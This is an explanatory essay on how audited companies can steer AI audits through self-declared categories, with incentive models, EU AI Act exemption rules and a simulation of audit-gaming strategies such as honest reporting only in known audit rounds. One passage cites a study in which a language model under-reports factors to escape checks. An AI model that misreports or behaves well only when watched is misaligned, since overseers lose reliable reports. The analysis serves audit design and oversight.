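# Self-reported classifications in AI audits: how far the audited party can control the outcome

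## How a self-reported category can decide an AI audit

In an AI audit, a qualified reviewer examines evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reports whether certain claims are true, whether the system meets a certain standard, or both. The audited party is the company, agency or employer under examination. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures or describes a system, for instance by testing how often a model gives dangerous instructions. Verification determines whether a specific claim is true. The paper's example is a claimed figure for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

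The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on communications policy, observed in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that outside audits will often start from the audited organisation's self-assessment. The reviewer then begins with facts that the organisation selected and wrote down.

Some of those facts also serve as classification inputs, which are facts or categories that determine which rules, tests or pass marks apply. Training compute is one when a law covers only models above a given figure. Another is a risk tier, such as "high-risk", which sets how strict the duties on a system are. A third is a finding on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which its developer must add safeguards or stop. That finding depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out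 the most the model can do.

Self-classification means that the audited party assigns its own category, whether or not anyone checks it afterwards. The party's power over the audit outcome depends on how much the category affects that outcome. "Audit outcome" here means whether an audit takes place, what it covers, the standard applied and the conclusion reported.

### Where the category enters

A self-reported category has its largest effect on whether an audit happens at all. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU can be placed in the strictest class. The European Commission put three services in that class after they "declared" that they had reached the threshold, according to its press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Each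 must therefore undergo a yearly audit by an outside auditor, as the trade publication Search Engine Journal reported in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Each company's own user count thus led to an audit that smaller services do not have to undergo.

Once an audit is under way, the category affects its scope. NTIA recommends that auditors examine whether a system is fit for purpose in its "intended, likely, or actual" setting. An auditor who takes the purpose from the company's product description may test something different from one who watches customers use the product. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on confidential information.

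A system's category also determines which standard it must meet. In *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), NTIA endorsed tiers because they keep duties in proportion to a system's risks and capabilities. One commenter proposed a "baseline plus" scheme, with common duties for every system and more for riskier ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the category also determines who does the checking. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and policing, that normally make a system high-risk. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), only the biometric systems on that list require third-party assessment. The vast majority of the others will go through internal control, in which the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it as its own) does the assessment itself.

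Finally, the self-reported category can affect how readers understand the published conclusion. A report that a system "meets the requirements for low-risk products" can be accurate and still mislead a reader who takes "low-risk" for the auditor's finding when it was the company's premise. NTIA considers disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical for comprehension and comparison. Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels to show readers how much the auditor took on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception, and Brundage and colleagues judge the upper two levels infeasible for now.

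### A test of control

One can measure the audited party's control over the audit outcome with a thought experiment that changes only the declared category and holds the system and the evidence fixed. The outcome is a function $O(s, e, c)$ of the system $s$, the evidence $e$ and the declared category $c$. If $O(s, e, c_1)$ differs from $O(s, e, c_2)$ and the audited party is free to declare either category, it can choose between the two outcomes. If somebody else works out the right category from $s$ and $e$ and overrides a wrong entry, the declaration doesn't affect the outcome.

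Suppose employers use a program to screen incoming CVs. It copies each applicant's education and work history into a standard form, compares the form with the job description, gives a score from 0 to 100 and lists applicants by score. Recruiters mostly open the top twenty. The program's maker has the code, the design documents and a log of 10,000 scored applications. All of these facts stay the same throughout the example.

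The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) supply a realistic dividing line, though the text is a consultation draft. Under the draft, a recruitment tool that scores or ranks applicants is high-risk. A tool that merely converts file formats, or sorts degrees into standard categories without weighing them, may count as preparatory and escape the high-risk tier. Suppose an audit scheme adopts this line and demands an outside bias audit of every tool above it. (The outside audit is part of the invention, since the AI Act would leave this program to internal control.)

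| Audit outcome | Declared as a ranking tool | Declared as a clerical aid |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scheme require an audit? | Yes | No |
| What does a review cover? | Scores and rankings, compared across groups of applicants | If a customer pays for a review anyway, whether the program copies dates and job titles correctly |
| Which standard applies? | A limit on differences in selection rates between groups | A limit on copying errors |
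| What does the published conclusion say? | Pass or fail as a selection tool | "Accurate document processing", or nothing |

Every row changes with the declaration, but the applicant in twenty-first place fares the same under both. Under this scheme, the maker has complete control as long as nobody opens the log. A reviewer who opened it would find 10,000 scores and reject the clerical label within minutes. If the scheme requires a reviewer to check the log before accepting any declaration, the maker can no longer get the results in the right-hand column. If reviewers check only sometimes, the maker has partial control, which depends on the detection probability, the chance that someone examines a wrong classification and finds the error.

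The test can understate the audited party's control because it holds the evidence fixed, and the party may be able to change the evidence too. For example, the test does not measure a maker's power to remove the scores from the log before the reviewer arrives. This is one reason why Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade provider-controlled logs as weak evidence. A positive result does not prove misconduct, because a maker who truthfully declares a ranking tool had the same opportunity to control the outcome as one who lies.

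### Three routes to a lighter category

The crudest way for the maker to get the program into the clerical category is to leave the score in the program and falsely state in its filing that the program only converts and files documents.

A different maker might sell a program that gives no score but highlights the words in each CV that also occur in the job advertisement. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission suggests that software displaying an unaltered employment history may fall outside the high-risk class, and that labelling material "useful" or "less useful" is more than a narrow procedural task. Highlighting lies somewhere between the two. The maker could argue that it is clerical, though it might well lose, because the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly. But if the maker describes the feature fully, it has not lied by choosing the favourable reading of an unclear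 rule.

The remaining way to get a lower category is to change the product. The maker removes the scoring and sorting, so recruiters receive converted CVs in order of arrival. The category is lower because the product poses less risk, which is what a tiered law should encourage. In the notation above, $s$ has changed, so the lighter outcome is not evidence that the maker controls the audit.

The Commission's draft addresses two changes that are real only on paper. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a tool out of the high-risk class. If the maker moves the score into a second program that reads the output of the first, the Commission would assess both programs together wherever their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

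The false statement is the only one of these routes that is plainly dishonest. A favourable reading can be cynical, as when a company consults lawyers until one agrees with it, but a regulator needs evidence of what the company believed to show that. HMRC, the UK tax authority, draws similar lines in *Tax gaps* (2025), which lists evasion, losses over legal interpretation and avoidance separately. It describes avoidance as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". The split CV program resembles avoidance. The list has no category for people who owe less tax because they earned less, since no tax is missing.

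An honest mistake can produce the same filing, word for word, as fraud. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of one large international company used a web questionnaire to classify AI systems under the AI Act. In eleven observed sessions, people struggled with basic terms such as "AI system" and "safety component". When asked about banned practices, several considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use, and often misclassified it as a result. This mistake pushes a system towards a stricter category, so confusion does not always favour the company. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, even though they could open definitions and examples with a click. That figure does not measure how many classified their system wrongly.

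Tax data give a rough idea of what might cause wrong self-reports. In *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026), HMRC put unpaid tax at £59.2 billion and attributed 35% of it to failure to take reasonable care, 16% to error and 12% to evasion. HMRC's 2025 edition describes this kind of breakdown as illustrative because it rests partly on assumptions and expert judgement, and AI developers differ from small businesses filing tax returns. Still, the largest cause, failure to take reasonable care, is neither innocent nor fraudulent. A company that stands to gain from a light category has little reason to look hard for facts that would rule it out.

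### Why regulators ask the company

Regulators rely on self-reporting because the audited party holds the code, the training records and the test results. NTIA counts this access as the main advantage of self-assessment. Regulators depend on the provider even more under the AI Act, because a system's category follows from its intended purpose, which the European Commission equates with the purpose the provider defines. An outsider can test whether the product and the marketing match that purpose, but the provider has to state it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the result: no regulator approves a system before it goes on sale, providers classify their own risk level, and outside assessment is required only in limited circumstances.

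Sorting systems by their self-declared tier costs a regulator less than inspecting them all. To find out which tier a system belongs in, an inspector has to do part of the audit before knowing whether it is needed. If one system in twenty belonged in the strict tier, a regulator who inspected them all would carry out twenty inspections for each strict-tier system found. Brundage and colleagues note that audits cost more when they provide more assurance and that some of this cost will always remain, so somebody has to decide where to spend the effort.

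Parts of industry have argued against requiring more than self-assessment. One comment to NTIA opposed compulsory third-party audits of employment tools, arguing that there were no mature standards for measuring bias and that audits might be burdensome and infringe intellectual property. The software trade group BSA warned that companies would write less thorough internal assessments if they had to publish them. These objections had some force in 2024, when NTIA found that internal evaluation was more mature than independent evaluation. But NTIA still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

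### Self-reported and unverified are different things

A self-reported input is one the audited company supplied, whether or not anyone has checked it. It can be independently verified, meaning that someone the company does not control checks it against evidence the company could not freely alter. A category the company did not choose can still be unverified, as when an official assigns it after reading only the company's brochure. A scheme can also restrict changes after the check by using locked fields, which are entries in the audit record that the audited party cannot set, or cannot change once set, without another party's approval and a visible trace.

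ChatGPT's designation depended on its user count and its type of service. OpenAI supplied the user count, reporting about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function. The Commission determined the type of service itself. *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, a legal commentary on the site Mondaq, explains that the Commission looked at what ChatGPT does, found that it searches the web in response to prompts, and treated it as a search engine regardless of what OpenAI calls it. OpenAI's choice of label therefore had no effect on the outcome. Its user count could have affected the outcome, but the figure was more than three times the threshold, and no plausible change in counting method would have brought it below. Roblox reported 46.6 million users, less than 4% above the threshold. For a service that close, the choice of counting method could decide whether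 the annual audit takes place.

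## When misreporting pays and how it can pass a check

The maker of the CV-screening program can avoid an outside bias audit by declaring the program a clerical aid. Whether the lie is worth telling depends on what the maker saves with the lighter category ($B$), the detection probability ($q$) and the penalty if someone detects the lie ($F$). A maker that cares only about expected money gains from lying when

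$$B > qF.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the lighter category saves the maker €400,000 in audit fees, testing and delayed sales, and that the penalty for a false declaration is €5 million. Lying then loses money on average only if $q$, the chance of being caught and penalised, exceeds 400,000 / 5,000,000, or 8%. That is hard to achieve because an examination can miss the error. If a regulator examines one declaration in ten and recognises half of the false ones it examines, $q$ is 5%. The expected penalty is then €250,000, so the maker gains €150,000 on average.

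The condition assumes that the maker keeps its saving after detection. If the regulator also orders the full audit, the lie pays only when $(1-q)B > qF$, and the break-even value of $q$ falls to $B/(B+F)$, or about 7.4%. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses this version of the condition for a party that submits its reasoning to an auditor, and also counts the cost of preparing a false report. In the CV example, the cost of doctoring a log would be subtracted from $B$.

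A fixed penalty deters less as the saving grows. If the maker stood to save €2 million, the break-even $q$ would be 40%. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites two real penalties that depend on the amount at stake. Chinese export-control fines run from five to ten times the illicit turnover, so if the turnover is the gain, the break-even $q$ is between 10% and 20%. A Virginia driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus up to $100. A $100 surcharge is severe for a $5 toll but would do little to deter someone who stood to save $400,000.

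If $q$ is zero, no finite penalty deters a profitable lie, because nobody can detect it. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states this for operators who report which type of AI model they run. A maker that can delete the scores from its log may also face a $q$ of zero.

### Reputation, whistleblowers and personal liability

Reputational damage adds to the penalty. If customers leave after a public finding and the maker loses $R$ in profit, the condition becomes $B > q(F+R)$. With an invented $R$ of €3 million, the break-even $q$ falls from 8% to 5%. This added deterrent depends on customers finding out and caring, so $R$ is close to zero when a regulator settles in private.

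Whistleblowers raise $q$. Suppose the regulator's own checks have a 5% chance of finding the lie, and an employee has an independent 4% chance of reporting it. The combined $q$ is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8%, which is just enough to make the lie unprofitable. An employee might also know about things a document reviewer would miss, such as the deleted scores.

Personal liability makes the signer's own gains and losses matter, as well as the company's. Say the manager who signs the declaration would earn a €20,000 bonus from the lighter category and would personally owe a €500,000 fine if someone exposed the lie. The manager's break-even $q$ is 4%. At a $q$ of 5%, the company gains from the lie but the manager loses, so the manager has a reason not to sign. That reason disappears if the company promises to pay the fine.

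Personal liability matters most for companies that can't pay the full penalty. A start-up with €2 million in assets can lose at most €2 million, however large the fine, so its break-even $q$ is 20%. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models this limit by capping fines at the offender's wealth. It also shows that the threat of prison for a false report lets an authority achieve the same deterrence while examining fewer people.

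### Which declarations to check

A regulator with a limited budget has to decide which declarations to examine. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a similar problem, in which two people agree in advance to share a random income that only one of them sees. For instance, a borrower sees how much a business project earned, but the lender can learn this only through costly verification. Their contract lists what the borrower pays after each result and which results call for verification.

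The payment must be the same for every result that nobody verifies, because the borrower would otherwise report whichever of those results required the smallest payment. A borrower who wants to pay less must submit to verification. Townsend proves that the best contract of this kind verifies only results below some cut-off. It looks like an ordinary loan, in which the borrower either repays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy and lets the lender inspect the books. In a tiered audit scheme, the strict tier's duties correspond to the fixed payment, and a claim to a lighter tier corresponds to a request to pay less. A scheme modelled on this contract would therefore check the companies that claim the lighter tier.

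The proof assumes that verification always reveals the truth, that both people know the odds of each result and that the borrower dislikes risk. It also restricts the cost of verification, which in one version can rise with the size of the relief and in another is fixed, with a lender who is indifferent to risk. Finally, the contract must verify a given result either always or never, which Townsend shows is wasteful. In his example with two possible incomes, the lender can randomly skip a small share of checks on claims of low income, and a borrower with the high income still won't lie, because a detected lie would leave the borrower with nothing. He determined little about the best random rule in general.

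Kaplow and Shavell study law enforcement rather than private contracts. In their simplest model, an authority examines people with probability $p$ and fines anyone who committed a harmful act an amount $s$. A person who would gain $b$ from the act commits it if $b \geq ps$. The authority offers a smaller but certain payment $r$ to anyone who reports the act. Offenders accept if $r \leq ps$. If the authority sets $r = ps$, the same people commit the act as before, but the authority no longer has to examine those who report it. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that adding self-reporting to any enforcement scheme that lacks it can make the scheme cheaper without changing behaviour.

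When acts differ in how harmful they are, the authority should examine people who report no harmful act most often, and people who report the worst acts never. The probability of examining report $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\bar r - r_i}{\bar s - r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the payment for that report, $\bar r$ is the highest payment for any truthful report and $\bar s$ is the largest possible sanction. To apply this to tiers, take the cost of each tier as its $r$. Let the strict tier cost €400,000, a middle tier €250,000 and the light tier nothing, with a maximum sanction of €5 million. The regulator should examine 8% of light-tier declarations, about 3.2% of middle-tier declarations and no strict-tier ones. The 8% is the break-even rate from the start of this section. The incentive arithmetic carries over to tiers, but the conclusions about social welfare may not, since the cost of a strict tier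 is a duty and not a fine for doing harm.

The invented scheme for CV software does the reverse, because it audits only the declared ranking tools. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds the same weakness when a language model reports how much various factors influenced its answer. If the chance of a check depends on the report, the model can reduce scrutiny by under-reporting a factor. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks made regardless of the report made truthful reporting better than full suppression in almost all test cases. This evidence is about models, not companies, but reserving a small share of checks for light-tier declarations would serve the same purpose.

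Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes accurate examinations and people who are indifferent to risk, but their main results survive when people dislike risk. Errors make enforcement more expensive: if reviewers miss 30% of the false light-tier declarations they examine, the regulator must examine about 11.4% of all light-tier declarations to keep $q$ at 8%. Reviewers may also reject true declarations. In the model, every guilty person has already confessed, so anyone the authority punishes for a false report is innocent.

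Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why people misreport in practice. The reward for honesty may be too small. People may underestimate the penalty or not know what they did, like a firm unaware that it uses a regulated chemical. Others know that their lie would be unusually hard to detect. A penalty aimed at calculated lies will do little about the employees who could not tell whether their software was an "AI system". In Das and colleagues' model, every liar can expect the same payoff, so the people who lie are those who would get less by telling the truth. In a tiered scheme, the companies whose correct tier costs the most therefore have the strongest reason to misreport.

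### How the company's sample sets the tolerance

In the basic version of both older models, a check reveals the truth. But an auditor who checks a reported rate has to allow for chance, and a company can exploit that allowance. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate this over twelve reporting rounds. The auditor commits to an audit policy before the first round, and the company sees the policy before reporting. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. *Audit Games* (2013) had already modeled auditing as one, with an auditor who also chose the punishment.

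In each round, the company reports a fairness score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and states how many cases the score rests on. If the auditor examines that round, the auditor learns the true score and flags the report when

$$|\hat m - m| > \epsilon + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat m$ is the reported score, $m$ is the true score and $n$ is the company's sample size. The term $\epsilon$ is any extra tolerance the regulator grants, which is zero in the main results. The square root measures how far a score from $n$ cases typically differs from the true score by chance, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence.

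The company chooses the number of cases, $n$, so it also chooses the tolerance. For a reported score of 0.5, the tolerance is about 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. An overstatement of 0.05 would therefore fail the check with 1,000 cases but pass with 100, and the threshold is about 384 cases. Suppose a scheme put every system that scored at least 0.50 in a lighter tier. A company with a true score of 0.47 could test 100 cases, report 0.52 and get the lighter tier.

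Burnat and Davidson test five ways for a company to report:

- Under Delay, the company reports the score from two rounds earlier.
- Under Drift, it adds 0.05 to the true score in every round.
- Under Cherry-pick, it makes five noisy estimates and reports the highest, which adds about 0.045 on average.
- Under Attrition, it cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100 whenever the true score is below 0.40, and adds 0.05 to the result.
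- Under OffAuditDrift, it reports honestly in the rounds that the auditor will examine and adds 0.05 in all the others.

Each of these runs against five audit policies, over rounds numbered 0 to 11. One-shot examines only round 5. Periodic examines rounds 2, 5, 8 and 11. Scheduled-random examines four rounds picked at random, but the company knows which ones. Min-sample floor follows the Periodic schedule and also flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Suspicion-escalation starts with rounds 4 and 8, and examines every later round once it has found a gap above 0.04.

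The table gives the average round of first detection over 30 runs, with the harm counted in unexamined rounds in brackets. Harm is the misstatement multiplied by the number of cases in the report. For example, Drift under Periodic leaves eight unexamined rounds, each with 1,000 cases and a misstatement of 0.05, so the harm is 400. The true score starts at 0.50 in every row except Attrition, where it starts at 0.30 so that the company uses the small sample in nearly every round.

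| Company's strategy | One-shot | Periodic | Scheduled-random | Min-sample floor | Suspicion-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 (225) | 6.4 (163) | 7.2 (169) | 6.4 (163) | 8.7 (164) |
| Drift | 5.0 (550) | 2.0 (400) | 1.3 (400) | 2.0 (400) | 4.0 (200) |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 (507) | 2.7 (375) | 2.3 (379) | 2.7 (375) | 4.4 (236) |
| Attrition | Never (54) | Never (39) | Never (40) | 2.0 (39) | Never (20) |
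| OffAuditDrift | Never (550) | Never (400) | Never (400) | Never (400) | Never (500) |

Every policy catches Drift at its first audit. The low harm figures for Attrition are misleading, because the company has removed 900 of its 1,000 cases from the report. Burnat and Davidson count the harm to those people separately, and it is 534 under all five policies. The sample floor detects Attrition in round 2 but does not bring the missing people back into the report.

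A stricter auditor would also flag more honest companies. When Burnat and Davidson gave an honest company ordinary sampling noise, Periodic flagged it at least once in 16.5% of runs. A standard correction for repeated testing reduced this to 4% but delayed detection of Cherry-pick from round 2.7 to round 4.2.

### Why each remedy closes only one gap

The sample floor works against Attrition because the company can no longer choose a wide tolerance. With at least 500 cases, the tolerance is about 0.044, so an overstatement of 0.05 no longer fits within it. The floor has no effect on OffAuditDrift, where the company uses the full sample and tells the truth whenever the auditor looks. However, a company that really has only 300 users would fail every audit. Burnat and Davidson suggest this as one reason why regulators rarely set such floors. They add that a company could challenge any particular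 number in court, and that EU law leaves companies much discretion over method.

Escalation works against a company that overstates in every round. After the first audit finds a gap, the auditor examines all the later rounds, and the harm from Drift falls from 400 to 200. Part of that fall occurs because the simulation leaves harm in examined rounds out of the total, even though the company goes on overstating after detection.

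Escalation fails against Attrition. Burnat and Davidson write that the gap never crosses the suspicion threshold, but the gap of 0.05 is above the threshold of 0.04, and the harm figure of 20 matches four unexamined rounds instead of ten. The auditor therefore seems to have escalated and examined every round from the fourth onwards. The extra audits found nothing because they used the same wide tolerance. Escalation also fails against OffAuditDrift, because the first audits find no gap and the auditor never escalates. The harm is 500, worse than under Periodic, because the policy starts with two audits instead of four.

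Escalation could work better with a source of suspicion outside the scheduled audits. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies providers who run AI models for others and can lose a deposit if they cheat. In its numerical example, a stronger suspicion signal cut the routine audit rate needed for deterrence from 37% to 14.5%. But Das and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an auditor who merely reacts to the overall pattern of reports gains nothing over one who fixes the audit probabilities in advance.

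A company can also choose which cases go into its sample. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers an audit in which the company declares what mix of situations its AI system handles and the auditor draws test cases from that mix. Declaring more of the easy situations raises the chance of a pass. deVadoss proposes a penalty that depends on how far the declared mix differs from actual use, and proves that in general no finite penalty makes the declaration exactly true. Halving a small distortion halves the company's gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the gain from a small enough distortion always exceeds the penalty. The penalty does limit how much failure the company can hide. By contrast, a large enough penalty can deter a company from declaring a false tier as long as $q$ is above zero, because the company gets either the whole saving or none of it.

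### What the simulation leaves open

Burnat and Davidson set their parameters from published summary statistics about the DSA Transparency Database, where online platforms file the reasons for their content-moderation decisions. The simulation did not use the platforms' own records. The overstatement of 0.05, for instance, is in line with differences between platforms, but platforms can differ without anyone misreporting. The results therefore can't show how often real companies overstate their figures or which of the five strategies they prefer; that would take field evidence.

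Some of the results also depend on the choice of parameters. Attrition succeeds because the simulated company can cut its sample to a tenth. If the company could cut its sample only to half, every policy that examined a round would catch the overstatement. The simulated companies follow fixed scripts and do not look for their best response to a policy. They lose nothing when they are caught, so the simulation has no $B$ or $F$ and cannot show whether any of these policies would deter a lie.

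### Public and secret schedules

OffAuditDrift succeeds only because the company knows which rounds the auditor will examine, so Burnat and Davidson call their result a worst case. They distinguish it from a scheme where the auditor announces that the rounds are random but keeps the draw private, and from one where the policy itself is secret. They expect that with a private draw, audited rounds would no longer be guaranteed to look clean, but they did not test this.

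Suppose the auditor secretly picks four of the twelve rounds, with every set of four equally likely, and the company reports on 1,000 cases. A company that adds 0.05 in one round has a one-in-three chance of being caught. If it does so in eight rounds, as OffAuditDrift does under Periodic, it escapes detection only if the four audits fall on its four honest rounds, which has a 1 in 495 chance of happening. With the same number of audits on a public schedule, it always escapes detection.

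An auditor who keeps the selection of cases secret could change it later to favour or punish a company. deVadoss proposes a sealed audit to prevent this. Before the AI system handles its first case, the auditor randomly selects which cases to examine and publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that hides the selection but would expose any later change to it. After the system has handled the cases, the auditor reveals the selection and anyone can check it against the code. Because the auditor decides how many cases to select, the company can no longer widen the tolerance by reporting on fewer. deVadoss has tested the method only on synthetic data. It also requires someone independent to judge the outcome of each selected case, because a company that judged its own cases could record failures as successes.

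## Risk tiers that providers and agencies assign to themselves

Under the EU's AI Act, providers classify their own systems. A provider whose system has a use listed in Annex III can still conclude that an exemption applies. How far the provider controls the outcome depends on how much discretion the rules allow and on the consequences of misclassifying the system.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

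The European Commission's *Article 6* page, part of an online guide to the EU AI Act, describes two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers AI systems that are products such as medical devices, or safety components of them, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second covers only the specific uses that Annex III lists within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

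The provider's own account of its product matters on both routes. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which has amended the Act since 27 July 2026, narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency falls outside the term. However, a component whose failure would endanger people still counts, whatever its maker intended, and an engineer can test this by asking what happens when the component breaks.

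Annex III has fewer physical tests of that kind. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission considers an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering. The firm is meeting its own legal duty and is not acting for the police, so the software is not high-risk under the law-enforcement heading. If a police force delegated the work to the firm, the same software could be high-risk.

### Four grounds for an exemption

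Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions. The examples below follow the Commission's draft.

| Condition | A use that may qualify | A use that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Judging which applicants suit the school |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
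| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding anomalies in a teacher's past grading | Replacing a grade without proper human review |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome for a particular claim |

The European Commission reads the rules as requiring a provider to meet only one of the conditions, even if some risk remains, with no separate assessment of that risk. But it wants providers to interpret each condition in light of the general requirement that the system does not materially influence a decision. A provider can describe what its software produces but may know much less about how heavily a busy official will rely on it.

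The condition on past decisions allows software to prompt a second look at a human decision, as long as people had finished the original assessment and then meaningfully review the case themselves. But the provider claims the exemption before the first sale, when no customer has reviewed anything. If the customer's staff later accept every flag without reading the file, the review that the exemption depended on never happened.

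None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling has three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating something personal, such as a person's reliability or performance at work. AI systems always involve automated processing, so the provider has to assess only the other two. In an example from the Commission's draft, software that looks for unusual hiring decisions might qualify for an exemption, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Software that assesses the customs risk of a shipment from its route and container number does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

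This bar would apply to the maker of the CV-screening program from the earlier sections as soon as the program scored an applicant. The variant that only highlights words from the job advertisement is as hard to classify here as it was under the procedural exemption. According to the Commission, even sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because that depends on the purpose.

### The file and the register

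A provider that claims an exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market. The European Commission expects the file to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which exemption condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider keeps the file and gives it to a national authority if asked, but no one has to read it before the system goes on the market.

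Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register the exempted system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept this duty but no longer requires the entry to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available. The entry still gives the system's intended purpose and the condition the provider claims. An outsider can therefore learn that the CV program's maker relied on the "preparatory task" condition, but not how the maker justified it.

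The European Union said the shorter entry would reduce costs, and called registration itself crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Omitting the summary seems to save little, since the provider must write out its reasoning for the file anyway. The loss is larger for journalists, researchers and rejected applicants, because Article 6 gives them no right to ask for the file.

The Commission encourages customers to check the register before they buy. Customers have little reason to dispute an exemption they find there, because it frees them from the high-risk duties too. For example, an employer that uses an exempted CV program avoids its own high-risk obligations under the Act.

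The register also omits providers that conclude that their systems are not in Annex III at all. Article 6(4) requires documentation and registration only when a provider accepts that its system appears in Annex III but considers it exempt. The CV program's maker would have to register if it claimed that the program performed a preparatory task in recruitment, but not if it claimed to sell office software with no connection to recruitment. Random checks drawn from the register would miss any provider that made the second claim.

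### New dates and a reward for early sales

The Omnibus postponed the classification rules and the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for the product route. The European Union cited delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

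The start date for registration is less clear. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty is in Section 5. Read literally, that duty has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the exemption is in Section 1, and it makes little sense to register an exemption from a classification that does not yet apply. A more natural reading is that the duty takes practical effect in December 2027. Until then, the register can't show how many providers claim exemptions.

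The postponement also gives providers a reason to sell early. Annex III systems that are on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The European Union specified that a provider that has lawfully sold a single copy by then may keep selling copies of the same model under this exemption. The maker of a CV-ranking program could sell it to one employer in November 2027 and to a thousand more in 2028, with no high-risk duties for any of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

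The classification thus depends partly on the date of first sale and on the statement that the design has not changed significantly. Invoices can settle the date. The statement is harder to check, because software makers release updates all the time and are the first to judge whether any of them matters.

### When the disclaimer contradicts the marketing

The intended purpose that decides an Annex III classification comes from more than the document a provider shows a regulator. The Act's definition also covers instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A provider that says one thing in its terms of service and another on its website has therefore given two accounts of its system's purpose.

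The European Commission says in the general part of its draft guidelines that a provider cannot keep a system out of the high-risk tier by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote those uses. For example, if the CV program's terms prohibited customers from ranking applicants but its website promised to "show your ten best candidates first", the prohibition would not keep the program out of the tier.

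Vagueness does not help either. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. This matters for chatbots marketed for every kind of office work. (The Act's separate rules for the general-purpose models behind them depend largely on training compute.)

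The law firm Gowling WLG advises companies to keep their marketing, product and legal statements consistent, and warns that disclaimers will fail if customers are realistically going to use the system for high-risk purposes. The Commission focuses more narrowly on how the provider presents the system and what the system can do, and does not say that customers' behaviour alone would change the tier. A provider that consistently describes a narrow purpose might therefore keep the lighter tier even if some customers ignore the limits.

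Responsibility can pass to the customer. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer could then be responsible for a high-risk system without the documents it needs to assess the system.

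All these readings come from draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing guidelines. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a seller of compliance software, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early October. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

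### How an authority can overrule the provider

Article 80 allows a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, to check whether a provider has classified its system correctly. If the authority finds that an exempted system is high-risk, it can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action. According to the European Commission, the authority can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements.

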